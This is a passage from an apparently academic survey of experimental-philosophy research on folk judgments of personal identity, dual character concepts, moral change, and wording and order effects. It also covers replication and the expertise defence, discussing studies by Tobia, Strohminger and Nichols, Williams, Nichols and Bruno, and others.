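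In the other study, 132 people imagined having a root canal in a week or in a year and rated how anxious they felt. They were more anxious about the earlier appointment, but what they had read about traits made no detectable difference to their anxiety. Tierney and colleagues conclude that we think of ourselves as a set of traits when we consider punishment, and as something that outlasts those traits when we expect pain.

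Memory research offers a possible reason for this. Patients with severe amnesia can still know what their personality is like without remembering any events from their lives. When we remember an event from childhood, it seems to have happened to us, however much our personality has changed since. If people imagine future pain in the same way as they remember the past, expecting their personality to change shouldn't make them less afraid of the dentist.

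The experiments don't show that the two concepts are both about identity. A judge can give a reformed thief a lighter sentence without thinking that someone else committed the theft. The root canal study had only about 33 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. Fear of pain also doesn't have to involve an organism. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that most people believe in life after death, which a purely biological concept rules out.

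Having two concepts would also leave the hardest cases unsolved. We could say that Derek the person reaches Venus and Derek the animal does not. But the men on Venus and Mars have equally good copies of both his mind and his body, so we could not use either concept to choose between them.

### Where people agree about copies

People agree most clearly that Derek survives an ordinary trip by teleporter and that a living original is still the original when someone makes a copy. Roughly 85 percent of people give each answer. People are divided when the original dies after the copying and the story describes the copy's experience, or when one successor gets the memory and the other gets the personality. When there are two equally good successors, about 60 to 80 percent of people say that Derek is both of them, and few say that he is neither.

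De Freitas and Rips think that most people choose a single candidate whenever they have any reason to prefer one. This fits very well with cases where the original person is still alive. But it can't be a general rule about identity, because many people said that two boats were both Drifter, even though one had the original planks and the other had the history of use.

Wagner doubts that we can learn anything about real people from answers about copies. Our concept of a person developed in a world where people don't split in two, and he thinks it would have developed differently if they did. On this view, Reid's officer is a fair test because old soldiers do forget things, but a teleporter is not. Two years before Wagner's paper, Woike and colleagues had answered earlier critics of such stories by arguing that strange cases can be informative in the way visual illusions are. An illusion misleads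 us about an object's size, but it can reveal how the brain normally estimates size.

These cases are worth studying but, like illusions, they are most useful when nearly everyone responds to them the same way. Almost everyone agrees about the original who is still alive. The other answers depend much more on how the story describes the copy and on whether the two successors end up as one man, so some people may be deciding how to extend the concept of a person as they read.

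## How moral and evaluative judgments enter classification

Disagreements about the repaired boat or the man on Mars are mostly about which facts count, such as where the planks came from or who has the memories. But people can also classify things differently because they disagree about what is good. A man might have a studio, a degree in painting and plenty of customers, but paint only for the money. Many of us would hesitate to call him truly an artist, even though we know exactly what he does.

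Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013), in *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, explain such cases with *dual character concepts*, which have two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one evaluative, that can classify the same case in opposite ways. The descriptive criteria are concrete features, and the evaluative criteria are the abstract values that those features serve to realize. Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, give "artist" as the prototypical example, with artistic skill on the concrete side and aesthetic sensibility and values on the abstract side. The painter has the skill but lacks the values, and so meets only the descriptive criteria.

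One test for such concepts uses the words "good" and "true". "Artist" passes because "she is a good artist" and "she is a true artist" both sound natural and mean different things. "Bartender" fails because "he is a true bartender" sounds odd. Another test describes someone who has the right concrete features but doesn't care about the values associated with the concept, such as a researcher who collects data all day with no interest in the truth. Participants rate the statement that he is clearly a scientist in a sense, but ultimately isn't truly one.

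Knobe and colleagues tested seven concepts: scientist, art, criminal, teacher, rock music, mother and love. When a case had the category's concrete features but did not fulfil its value, people judged that it belonged to the category in one sense but not in another. They responded the same way to artificial concepts that the researchers built with both sets of criteria. The values that define a category evidently don't have to be our own, since the list includes "criminal" and a true criminal is hardly someone we admire.

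The two sides of "artist" are connected, because the skill is supposed to serve the values. This makes "artist" different from an ambiguous word like "bank". Someone who knows that a bank holds money can't infer that a river has banks too, and neither meaning is more genuine than the other. "Water" is a closer comparison, but its possible second sense concerns deep structure, not values.

Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, argues that words like "artist" have several related senses, as "book" does, and cites as evidence that French and Spanish mark these senses linguistically. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that we need a special class of dual character concepts. They conclude from three studies that much more general features of language use probably explain which sentences people accept. One such feature may be the looseness of the phrase "a sense in which", since there is also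 a sense in which a toy duck is a duck.

*Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017) argues, based on its first experiment, that the evaluative side of a social role is a commitment to fulfil the role's idealized basic function. On this account, the painter is not a true artist because he lacks that commitment, even if his pictures are excellent. A devoted amateur who paints badly could be a true artist without being a good one.

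### Losing a conscience

Values also affect whether people say someone is still the same individual. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) proposed that people regard moral traits as more essential to who someone is than any other part of the mind. In their first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace some of his brain tissue after a car accident. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

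The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, and 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects. It rose to 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and to 4.8, still less than one point past neutral, when he had lost his moral conscience. But 61 percent of the people who read about the lost conscience explained their answer by saying that morality itself gives a person his identity, while 34 percent of those who read about amnesia said this about memory.

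Three other studies compared many traits at once. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait and said how much each pill would change a person. In another, 318 people imagined that Jim's soul had moved into a new body and said which traits would go with it. In the third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes affected the friend's true self. The table gives the averages.

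| Kind of trait | Pill (0–100) | Soul (1–7) | Old friend (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 4.73 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | not analysed | 45.3 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 4.21 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.14 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.36 | 29.7 |

In the remaining study, 118 people read that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. They chose honesty in 89 percent of the trials where it appeared, creativity in 47 percent and messiness in 6 percent. Every moral trait was chosen more often than every nonmoral trait. Belief in souls or reincarnation made no detectable difference to these results.

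People thought fingerprints were the least likely of all traits to travel with the soul, so they were not simply picking whatever sets a person apart from others. They also distinguished between similar mental losses by how much each would affect relationships. A pill that stopped someone from recognizing loved ones scored 69.0, compared with 18.9 for one that stopped them from recognizing celebrities.

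However, memory counted for more than personality in the hyperspace experiments. Those experiments treated personality and psychology as one package, so we can't tell how much of its influence came from morality. Strohminger and Nichols also suggest that losing all your memories may matter more to you than to your friends.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

The real Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through his head in 1848, and some people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often use his story to show that a big enough change of character seems to make someone a different person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) pointed out that Gage had changed for the worse, and so wrote the pair of stories about Phineas that Schwenkler and colleagues later borrowed.

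On a scale from 1 (still the same person) to 7 (a different person), 140 readers gave Phineas an average rating of 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The difference is fairly small (0.36 standard deviations), but the amount of change can't explain it, because Phineas changes by the same amount in both stories.

Tobia found a similar effect (d = 0.40) with another 140 people and a story adapted from Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals signs a document that will give his land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. In the reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and the old man wants to give it to them. People were more inclined to judge that the young man and the old man were different people in the version where he abandoned the peasants.

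This second result may have a simpler explanation. Participants read that if the old man was a different person, the wife had to keep her promise, and that if he was the same person, he could release her from it. Someone who just wanted the peasants to get the land would answer "different person" in the original story and "same person" in the reversed one, which is the pattern Tobia found. The Phineas story doesn't have this problem because no outcome in the story depends on the answer.

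Strohminger and Nichols's ratings only partly match Tobia's finding. A friend who had become racist (74.1) or cruel (70.6) seemed more changed than one who had become generous (61.0) or humble (54.3). But a pill that cured psychopathy (73.6) seemed to change a person more than one that removed empathy (64.3), although the cure is surely an improvement. Some of these traits may make up a larger part of a person's character than others, whereas Tobia's two stories mirror each other exactly.

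The direction of change could also matter in medicine. Some philosophers have asked whether instructions that a person wrote while healthy still apply once Alzheimer's disease has made them seem like someone else. If Tobia is right, this impression may come from the patient having changed for the worse, not just from how much the patient has changed. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports an experiment suggesting that the direction of change affects neuroethical judgments too.

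### Nations, bands and a Nazi institute

People may think a person's good traits are the essential ones because they want to believe the best of one another. They have less reason to think well of a physics paper, so De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, tested stories about a nation, a band, a scientific paper, a university and a conference. In one story, the government of a country called Bellshore teaches people in most regions to speak freely, and later teaches people in most regions to discriminate against one another. Other participants read about the opposite change.

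The 234 participants agreed more strongly that the thing was no longer the same after a change for the worse (an average of 5.67 out of 7) than after a change for the better (4.99). The direction of change accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in answers (partial η² = .079), after allowing for differences between the stories. Both averages were above the midpoint, whereas both for Phineas were below it. This may be because we often say that a country "isn't the same country any more" without meaning that it has ceased to exist.

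The result was similar in another study with 216 people (5.58 and 4.58, partial η² = .088). These participants also rated whether Bellshore was still a country, or the band still a band, and the average was 6.51 out of 7, so they still considered a bad country to be a country. Their answers about identity were closely related to whether they thought the thing still reflected its "true essence", but the two questions are so alike that this doesn't explain much.

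The most informative study used the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional institution in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. The researchers told 640 people which was its "real essence", and then that a new rector had abolished one of them. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average out of 7, that it was no longer the same institute.

| Stated essence | Only academic subjects remain | Only Nazi ideology remains |
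|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 4.45 | 6.00 |
| Nazi ideology | 5.46 | 4.04 |

People's answers depended on whether the institute had kept its essence. Averaged over the two rows, the good change scores 4.96 and the bad one 5.02, so the morality of the change made almost no difference once people knew the essence. If people said "no longer the same" just to express disapproval, they should have said it more often about the Nazi curriculum in both rows. Values may therefore affect identity judgments mainly when people have to decide for themselves what is essential.

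In *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, Tobia and colleagues used the same institute to compare the effects of purpose and goodness. They added versions in which the institute stops teaching and becomes either an organization that helps Jews or a centre for weapons research. Participants rated whether the old institute still exists, with higher numbers meaning that it does. The average rating was 4.24 if it kept teaching and 2.75 if it stopped (partial η² = .146). The difference between good changes (3.83) and bad ones (3.15) was much smaller (partial η² = .034).

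An institute that becomes a weapons laboratory has changed far more than one that drops half its courses, so the larger effect isn't surprising. Judgments of purpose also involve values, because participants thought that good changes fitted the institute's "true purpose" better than bad ones. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose reached a similar conclusion about people. Using stories such as one about an injured hacker, they found that purpose, but not moral considerations, played a direct role in judgments of personal identity.

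### Ruth and Paul agree about the facts

Suppose a scout club called Pinewood has always spent half its evenings on prayer and patriotic ceremonies, and the other half teaching children to welcome people of every faith and family. A new leader drops the prayer and ceremonies. Ruth, a liberal, and Paul, a conservative, both have children in the club. They agree about who belongs to it, where it meets and what happened every evening before and after the change. They might still reason as follows.

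1. Ruth thinks the lessons about welcoming people were the best thing about Pinewood. Paul thinks the prayer and ceremonies were.
2. Each of them assumes that the best thing about the club is what it was really about.
3. Ruth concludes that the club is still Pinewood. Paul concludes that the real Pinewood no longer exists.

If the leader had dropped the other half of the programme, Ruth and Paul would each have given the other's answer. They can't settle the disagreement by learning more about what the club does, because they already know. Finding the founder's charter would help only if both accepted that the founder's purpose decides the matter. They may still agree on every practical question about the club. Neither is likely to think that Pinewood's lease has ended or that the parents who paid for the year are owed a refund.

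De Freitas and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among 244 people who read about a scout club and a conference. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that the organizations were no longer the same after a liberal shift (r = .25), and liberals were more likely to say so after a conservative shift (r = −.24). Political outlook accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in each case, so many pairs like Ruth and Paul would have given the same answer.

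### "Happy" and "intentionally"

Some words that seem to describe only a person's state of mind also depend on moral judgment. Suppose two women feel equally cheerful and satisfied, but one spends her days caring for her children and the other neglects hers to chase celebrities. People are more likely to call the caring mother happy. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, discuss this finding and similar ones about weakness of will and praise. If people assume everyone's true self is good, they may think the neglectful mother isn't happy deep down.

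The best-known example is "intentionally". In an experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to make money. He knows that it will harm the environment and says that he doesn't care. Eighty-two percent of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme will help the environment, and he again says that he doesn't care. Only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally.

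In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two explanations for effects like this. One is that the concept itself is not moral, but something else distorts how people use it. They may want to blame the chairman, for example, and worry that "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse. The other is that moral considerations are part of people's ordinary competence with the concept, so someone who ignored them would be using the word differently from everyone else.

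Judgments about the Russian's land are probably distorted, since participants could favour the peasants by choosing a particular answer. Tobia also considers that "Gage is no longer Gage" may be an exaggeration, like "I am not myself today". The words "artist" and "scientist" are better evidence that values can be part of a concept. Someone might understand the work of scientists but not see why anyone would deny that a careless fraud with a laboratory is a true scientist. That person would be missing something about how we use the word.

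The cases of the Iserlohn Institute and the neglectful mother suggest an explanation between these two. People's values may influence what they believe about a thing's essence or a person's true self, and they may then apply an ordinary concept based on that belief. "Same institute" would then have no moral meaning, but people with different values would still apply it differently.

Even a complete psychological explanation would not tell us whether people are making a mistake. Tobia points out that this depends on what personal identity is. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, the experiments are a reason to distrust our intuitions about Gage, but if it is relevant, those intuitions may be correct.

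### A different person or just a changed one

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that much of this research is about similarity rather than identity. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu explain the objection in *The moral self and moral duties* (2020) with the example of a man without a conscience. It makes sense to say that he seems like a different person, but it would make no sense to cancel his debts or give him a new passport.

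The wording of the experiments gives some support to Starmans and Bloom. In Strohminger and Nichols's study of pills, the top of the scale meant "completely different now", which is a natural way to describe one man who has changed a great deal. When participants were asked to count the people in the Phineas case, nearly all answered "one", which also supports Starmans and Bloom.

The effect of direction counts against the objection, because a kind man who becomes cruel has changed as much as a cruel man who becomes kind. It counts less if similarity is flexible and people give more weight to losing kindness than to gaining it. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* connects the Phineas effect with dual character concepts. If the connection holds, people may believe both that there is only one man and that he is no longer truly Phineas.

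Everett and colleagues looked for practical consequences by asking 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone they loved and a stranger. In one version, the swap left both patients with no conscience. In another it left them with no memories, and in a third their minds were unchanged. There was only enough medicine to save one patient. The researchers reasoned that if people thought a loved one had only become less like their former self, they would feel the same duty to that person as before.

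| What the patients lost | "Neither patient is my loved one" | "I would save neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% |
| Memories | 32% | 5% |
| Conscience | 40% | 23% |

People were more willing to let both patients die when the patients had no conscience, and Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were thinking partly about identity. But someone might refuse to save a person who had become dangerous while still believing it was the same person. The answers about memory are a bigger problem for this interpretation. Almost a third of those participants said that neither patient was their loved one, yet nearly all of them would have saved one of the two. Evidently, their beliefs about who the patients were didn't fully determine whom they felt they should save.

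A second study did not replicate the main result. In it, 288 people decided whether to take one of the patients home and care for them. The share who said neither patient was their loved one was 26 percent with no mental change, 31 percent after memory loss and 33 percent after loss of conscience, but these differences were not reliable.

Everett and colleagues also reply that similarity and identity can't be completely separated. Shared traits and attitudes are part of the psychological connection that Parfit thought matters in survival. That may be a good reason to care about similarity, but how many people there are is a separate question.

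Lithuanian makes the distinction easier to study because it has two phrases for "the same". When speakers contrast them, *tas pats* means the same individual and *toks pats* means exactly alike. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika found that once they had made this difference explicit, participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost their memories was the same person. Asking Lithuanians about the two Phineas stories using each phrase in turn could show whether becoming cruel affects judgments about *tas pats* as well as *toks pats*.

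## How wording, point of view and order change the answer

Whether someone seems to survive a strange procedure can depend on how it is described. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described one procedure in two ways and was drawn to opposite conclusions about who comes out of it.

In Williams's first description, A and B enter a machine that takes the information out of each brain and puts it into the other. Afterwards, the person with B's body has A's memories and character, and the person with A's body has B's. Williams calls them the B-body-person and the A-body-person to avoid assuming who is who. The experimenter will give one of them $100,000 and torture the other. Before the procedure, A and B each say, for purely selfish reasons, which person should get the money and which should be tortured.

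Suppose A asks that the B-body-person get the money, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim remembers making the request and complains that this isn't what he chose. Williams works through the other possible choices, and each time the person with A's memories talks as A would. It seems that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that A was wise to want the money to go to B's old body.

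In the second description, a man who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning and everything else you now remember. You will instead have false memories that fit the past of another living person, perhaps because the man has copied them from that person's brain. None of this is comforting. People can go mad and still feel pain, so you seem to have both the torture and the changes to your mind to fear.

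The table compares the descriptions, assuming that the A-body-person is the one who suffers.

| | "A and B exchange bodies" | "I will torture you tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| A's body | Gets B's memories and character, then torture | The same |
| B's body | Gets A's memories and character, then $100,000 | No mention |
| Name for the victim | "The A-body-person" | "You" |
| Natural conclusion | A has moved and gets the money | A has stayed and suffers the torture |

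Everything the man says in the second description could also be true in the first. But he calls the victim "you", and he leaves out the other person. Someone could object that this omission is decisive, because the person he leaves out is the one you will be.

Williams answers with a series of six cases. At the end of each, A's body undergoes torture.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
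3. A's character changes and he gets fictitious memories.
4. A's new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The experimenter also gives A's character and memories to B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and none of the later changes seems to remove that reason. What happens to A's body is the same in cases 5 and 6. If the victim in case 6 isn't A, then neither is the victim in case 5, who is exactly like him. In that case A must have stopped existing at some earlier step, since nobody else in case 5 has a better claim to be A. Anyone who says this has to explain which step it was.

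Williams thinks that calling some of these cases borderline and declining to draw a line may satisfy an observer but is useless to A. If I know that one of five people will get hurt, I can hope that it won't be me, because there will be a fact about who it was. A can't tell whether to be afraid if there will be no fact about whether A is the person hurt. Williams thinks it is even worse to say that we can decide the matter by convention. A court can decide who owns property that has gone through bewildering changes, but a similar ruling about who is A would give A no reason to stop fearing the pain.

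This is a good argument that A couldn't make much use of the answer "it is undecidable", but a weaker argument that the answer is false, since our fears may not be suited to such a case. Williams was not sure which option would be wise. He also noticed that the first description is persuasive partly because it is so neat. If the experimenter had stopped at case 5, or made two people with A's memories, "exchanging bodies" would no longer have seemed the obvious description.

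### Putting the two descriptions to ordinary people

Williams relied on his own reactions, so Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, looked for the same conflict in other people. As Tierney and colleagues describe the experiments, some participants first had to say what is required for someone in the future to be the same person as them. Over 70 percent mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. When asked directly about memory, over 80 percent denied that a future person could be them without any of their memories.

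Another group imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits. Afterwards, the doctors would have to give them a series of painful injections. These participants overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

The two results conflict if the groups were alike and both questions were about identity. If four in five people think a future person must have their memories to be them, and four in five would expect to feel the pain even without any memories, at least three in five must be inclined to say both. So the disagreement can't just be between people who favour the mind and people who favour the body.

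Nichols and Bruno also had people consider the conflict itself. They report that people largely continued to emphasize psychology, and that a majority chose psychological continuity when they had to say which kind of continuity mattered most. They took this as some support for the view that psychological characteristics are critical. However, *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* points out that this majority was not reliably different from an even split. Responses to their story about a brain transplant were also moderate. On a scale from 0 to 9, average agreement that the person survived was 5.95 when the memories survived and 4.09 when they didn't, neither far from the midpoint of 4.5.

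The same paper describes a much larger retest with yes-or-no answers. Each of 733 people imagined having either a brain transplant or an operation that wiped their brain. The stories also varied in whether the operation succeeded and whether painful injections followed. In all eight versions, most people said that they would survive or would feel the pain, even when neither their psychology nor their body continued. In a second experiment with 1,109 people, most still said so when the story stated that no stream of consciousness connected their experiences before and after.

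The researchers conclude that people don't contradict themselves about Williams's cases, because they have a very undemanding idea of survival. Perhaps they believe in a bare soul that can exist without any particular memories or body. But we might also ask "Do you survive the procedure?" about an ordinary operation, and the answer is normally "yes" if the patient wakes up. Many participants may have meant only that the patient didn't die during the procedure. A familiar phrase can lead people to answer a different question from the one the researchers intended, as Schwenkler and colleagues warn about "the same person".

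The retest also changed the question along with the story. Participants who read about injections had to say whether they would feel the pain, and the others had to say whether they would survive. When the operation failed, more people said "yes" in the versions with injections. The researchers attribute this to the pain, but it may be due to the different question. They also excluded 784 of the 1,517 people who started the first experiment, for leaving questions unanswered or failing a comprehension check.

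### "You" and "he"

Williams thought it significant that he had told the first story about A and B and the second about himself. People often assume that thinking about ourselves draws attention to the mind, while thinking about others draws attention to the body. His stories had the opposite effect. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, says that much of the later discussion has been about how to interpret this.

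The stories differ in more than their pronouns, so a proper test has to tell the same story from both points of view. Nichols and Bruno did this and found the same pattern of answers whether the story was about "you" or someone else. The pronoun therefore probably doesn't explain Williams's result. The emphasis on pain and the absence of a second character are more likely explanations.

Point of view can affect moral judgments, though. In *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used another story by Williams, in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers. He will let nineteen go if a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Some participants read about Jim, and others read a version in which the visitor was "you". In the "you" version, students were less inclined to say that the visitor had to shoot, while professional philosophers were more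 inclined to say so.

One could defend either group. A person may reasonably refuse to kill someone without blaming a stranger who makes the other choice. But if the participants were judging what morality requires of anyone in that position, the pronoun shouldn't matter, and it is hard to think of a justification that covers shifts in opposite directions. The experiment is less informative about the stories of boats and raccoons, which have no person whose place the reader could take.

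### Truetemp after a coin flip

The order in which people read stories can also affect their answers. The best-known example concerns Truetemp, a man with an altered brain who always forms correct beliefs about the temperature but has no idea why. He correctly believes that it is 71 degrees, and readers have to judge whether he knows it.

In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) gave students the Truetemp story before or after other stories. In one, which is clearly not a case of knowledge, someone forms a belief based on a coin flip and happens to be right. Another is a clear case of knowledge, in which someone learns a fact from a good scientific source. Students were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about the coin flip, and less willing after reading about the scientific source, apparently because they compared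 him with the person in the earlier story.

Jennifer Wright followed this up in *On Intuitional Stability* (2010). Her students judged a coin flip, a case of reliable testimony, Truetemp, and a man who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The order of the cases affected their answers about Truetemp and the barn but not about the coin flip or the testimony. The students were also more confident in their answers about the coin flip and the testimony.

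We would expect this pattern if people say "yes" whenever a case is far enough above a threshold, as in Hampton's formula P(yes) = Φ((s − c) / σ). Suppose reading about a coin flip lowers c, the threshold for calling something knowledge, by a quarter of σ. For a case exactly on the old threshold, the share of people who say "yes" rises from 50 to 60 percent. For a case 2σ above it, the share rises only from 97.7 to 98.8 percent, a change most experiments would miss. So an influence that is equally strong for all cases may be visible only in the unclear ones.

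Wright's result matters most for edge cases because they are unclear by design. People consistently call a coin flip a guess and a chair furniture, which may be reassuring, but we don't need surveys to settle those questions. The order of the stories is most likely to change people's answers about cases like the altered raccoon, and those are the answers we would most like to rely on.

Her finding about confidence also suggests that we should expect an answer to change easily if people are unsure of it. We can be less sure that a confident answer will stay the same. People were fairly certain which boat was Drifter, but a different group no longer favoured the repaired one when John's friends wanted Drifter for a museum instead of an outing.

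The order effect on Truetemp may be fragile. In *Truetemp Cooled Down*, Ziółkowski, Wiegmann, Horvath and Machery (2023) failed to replicate Swain, Alexander and Weinberg's result with larger samples. This casts doubt on one of the two order effects in Wright's study. We still have reason to expect people's answers about unclear cases to change more easily than their answers about clear ones, but we don't know that reading one story before another is usually enough to change answers about unclear cases.

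### How many results hold up

Florian Cova and a large team tried to repeat forty studies in experimental philosophy, which uses experiments to study people's judgments about philosophical cases. About 70 percent of the results replicated. Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* reports that the success rate depended heavily on what the original researchers had varied.

Most of the studies had varied the content of the story, which would include whether Phineas becomes kind or cruel but not which story comes first. These studies usually replicated. A smaller number had given everyone the same story and question but varied something else about the situation, or had compared different types of people, and these often failed to replicate.

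However, a result that replicates can still reflect confusion. If people reliably give one answer when a question mentions survivors and another when it mentions deaths, they are making the same mistake every time. The project identifies which changes in people's answers are real, but it doesn't establish which answers are right.

Edouard Machery, a member of the replication team, objected that the project had included very few comparisons between groups of people, and that these tested for smaller differences. In one of the failed replications, the original study had found no difference and the new one did.

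Machery's point about small differences is easy to check. With n people in each of two groups, the chance of detecting a difference is roughly

power = Φ(d√(n/2) − 1.96)

where d is the true difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation. One of the disputed replications had 422 participants, or 211 per group if the groups were equal. The original study had reported a d of about 0.41, and the replication would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. But published differences are often exaggerated. If the true value was 0.2, the chance of detecting it was only about 54 percent.

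Jonathan Phillips, who also worked on the project, at first calculated a chance of 83 percent, but he had entered the total number of participants as the number in each group. He then pointed out that a d of 0.2 in this study would be the difference between 2.15 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Joshua Knobe added in the same discussion that no further experiment could show whether such a small difference matters to philosophy. For classification, the difference would matter mainly if many people were close to changing their verdict.

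### Do people everywhere give the same answers?

Knobe has argued that judgments about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across groups of people and across situations. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he claims that odd patterns first found in one group keep turning up in others, where nobody had much reason to expect them. He acknowledges that researchers have also found some differences.

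One such pattern is the difference between harming and helping in the story about the chairman. In one study, children heard about a boy who brings home a frog, knowing how his friend will feel about it but not caring. Four-year-olds, the youngest who could understand that he didn't care, already thought it was more intentional when he upset her than when he made her happy. Vilius Dranseika and colleagues also tested Tobia's finding about moral change in six cultures. In five of them, people were significantly more inclined to see a different person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better. The Dutch results pointed the same way but were not significant.

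In Tobia's study, even when Phineas became cruel, the average answer was still on the "same person" side of the scale. Knobe therefore overstates the finding when he writes that people tend to say the original person no longer exists after becoming morally worse.

Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, reply that Knobe is seriously mistaken and gives a radically misleading picture of the research. Stich, Rose and Machery's *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy* contains evidence for both sides. In an early study, most American students of European background said that a man doesn't know his friend drives an American car if he is right only by luck, while most students of East Asian or South Asian background said that he does. But the samples were small, later studies failed to replicate the difference, and a study in 23 countries found that most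 people say the person in such cases doesn't know.

In one study, 83 percent of Tibetan Buddhist monks thought it permissible to push a large person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. 64 percent of other Tibetans agreed, but less than 15 percent of Americans did. Stich and colleagues caution that people with the same moral principles might give different answers because of their other beliefs. Most Italians and most Nasa also gave opposite answers about John's rowboat.

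Part of the dispute is about what should count as stability. Suppose that in one country 80 percent of people say Phineas is the same man if he becomes kind, and 60 percent say so if he becomes cruel. In another country, the figures are 45 and 25 percent. Knobe could rightly say that both countries show the same pattern, since the figure is 20 points lower when Phineas becomes cruel than when he becomes kind. Stich and Machery could rightly say that the countries disagree, since most people in the first say he is the same man and most in the second deny it. Someone who wants to understand how the mind works may care more about the shared pattern, but predicting what people would call the thing in front of them requires knowing their actual answers.

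### Mistakes and different questions

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. In the standard example, people prefer a medical procedure with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. The two rates are equivalent, so preferring one procedure to the other is a mistake.

We can estimate the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording, even if each person sees only one version. Suppose 70 percent of one random group say "yes" to one wording and 50 percent of another say "yes" to the other. At least 20 percent of people would then answer the two wordings differently. Each of those people must be wrong once if both wordings mean the same thing and concern the same facts, but could be right both times if the meanings differ.

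In a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke, all that John has heard about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous mathematical result. In fact, somebody else discovered it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. In 2004, Machery and colleagues asked Western and East Asian students whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel", and the two groups tended to answer differently.

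Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood noticed that people could take this question to mean either whom John thinks he is talking about or whom he is really talking about. In their own studies with the original wording, about 40 percent of Americans chose the man who took the manuscript, compared with about 57 percent of Westerners in 2004. When Sytsma and Livengood made it clear which question they meant, the answers changed considerably. People can consistently answer the two questions differently, just as someone can say that Derek's friend thinks he is on Venus but that he is really on Mars. Later studies using the clearer question have again found a difference between cultures, so the ambiguity doesn't explain all of that difference.

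People may likewise be answering a question about the town's rules when they call a liquid "water" more readily at a swimming pool than in a laboratory. The effect of the coin-flip story on answers about Truetemp, if there is one, is harder to justify, because neither the facts about him nor the wording of the question changes. One could defend the answers by saying that participants infer from the earlier story how strict a standard the researcher has in mind, but then participants should be willing to say that Truetemp knows by one standard and doesn't by another.

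One way to find out is to show people both versions and ask whether they stand by both answers. Nearly anyone who sees the two descriptions of the medical procedure together will withdraw one preference. Williams, who wrote both of his descriptions and could compare them, still felt drawn to both answers. When Nichols and Bruno's participants had to say what mattered most, a majority chose psychology, but it was too small to rule out an even split. Like Williams, some of them may have been applying two standards that no ordinary operation had forced them to rank.

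## Whether experts and careful reflection give different answers

Williams was a professional philosopher, and he spent far longer on his two descriptions than people spend on a survey. Some philosophers think only judgments like his should count as evidence. They accept that students change their answers when the wording or order of the stories changes, but doubt that trained people, or people who think hard, would do the same.

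According to the *expertise defence*, philosophers judge unusual cases better than other people, much as mathematicians are better at judging proofs. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that the defence requires philosophers' judgments to differ from other people's and to be less open to irrelevant influences. If the defence is right, reordering the cases should change philosophers' answers less than laypeople's.

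According to the *reflection defence*, anyone judges better after careful thought, and people in experiments mostly give the first answer that occurs to them. If this is right, people who think longer should answer differently. When philosophers already agree about a case, longer thought should also bring people's answers closer to the philosophers' answer.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority think moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it.

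### The switch and the hiker

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups. One question was whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups' answers. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later accepted. When they saw the cases in one order, 62 percent agreed that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, compared with 46 percent when they saw them in another.

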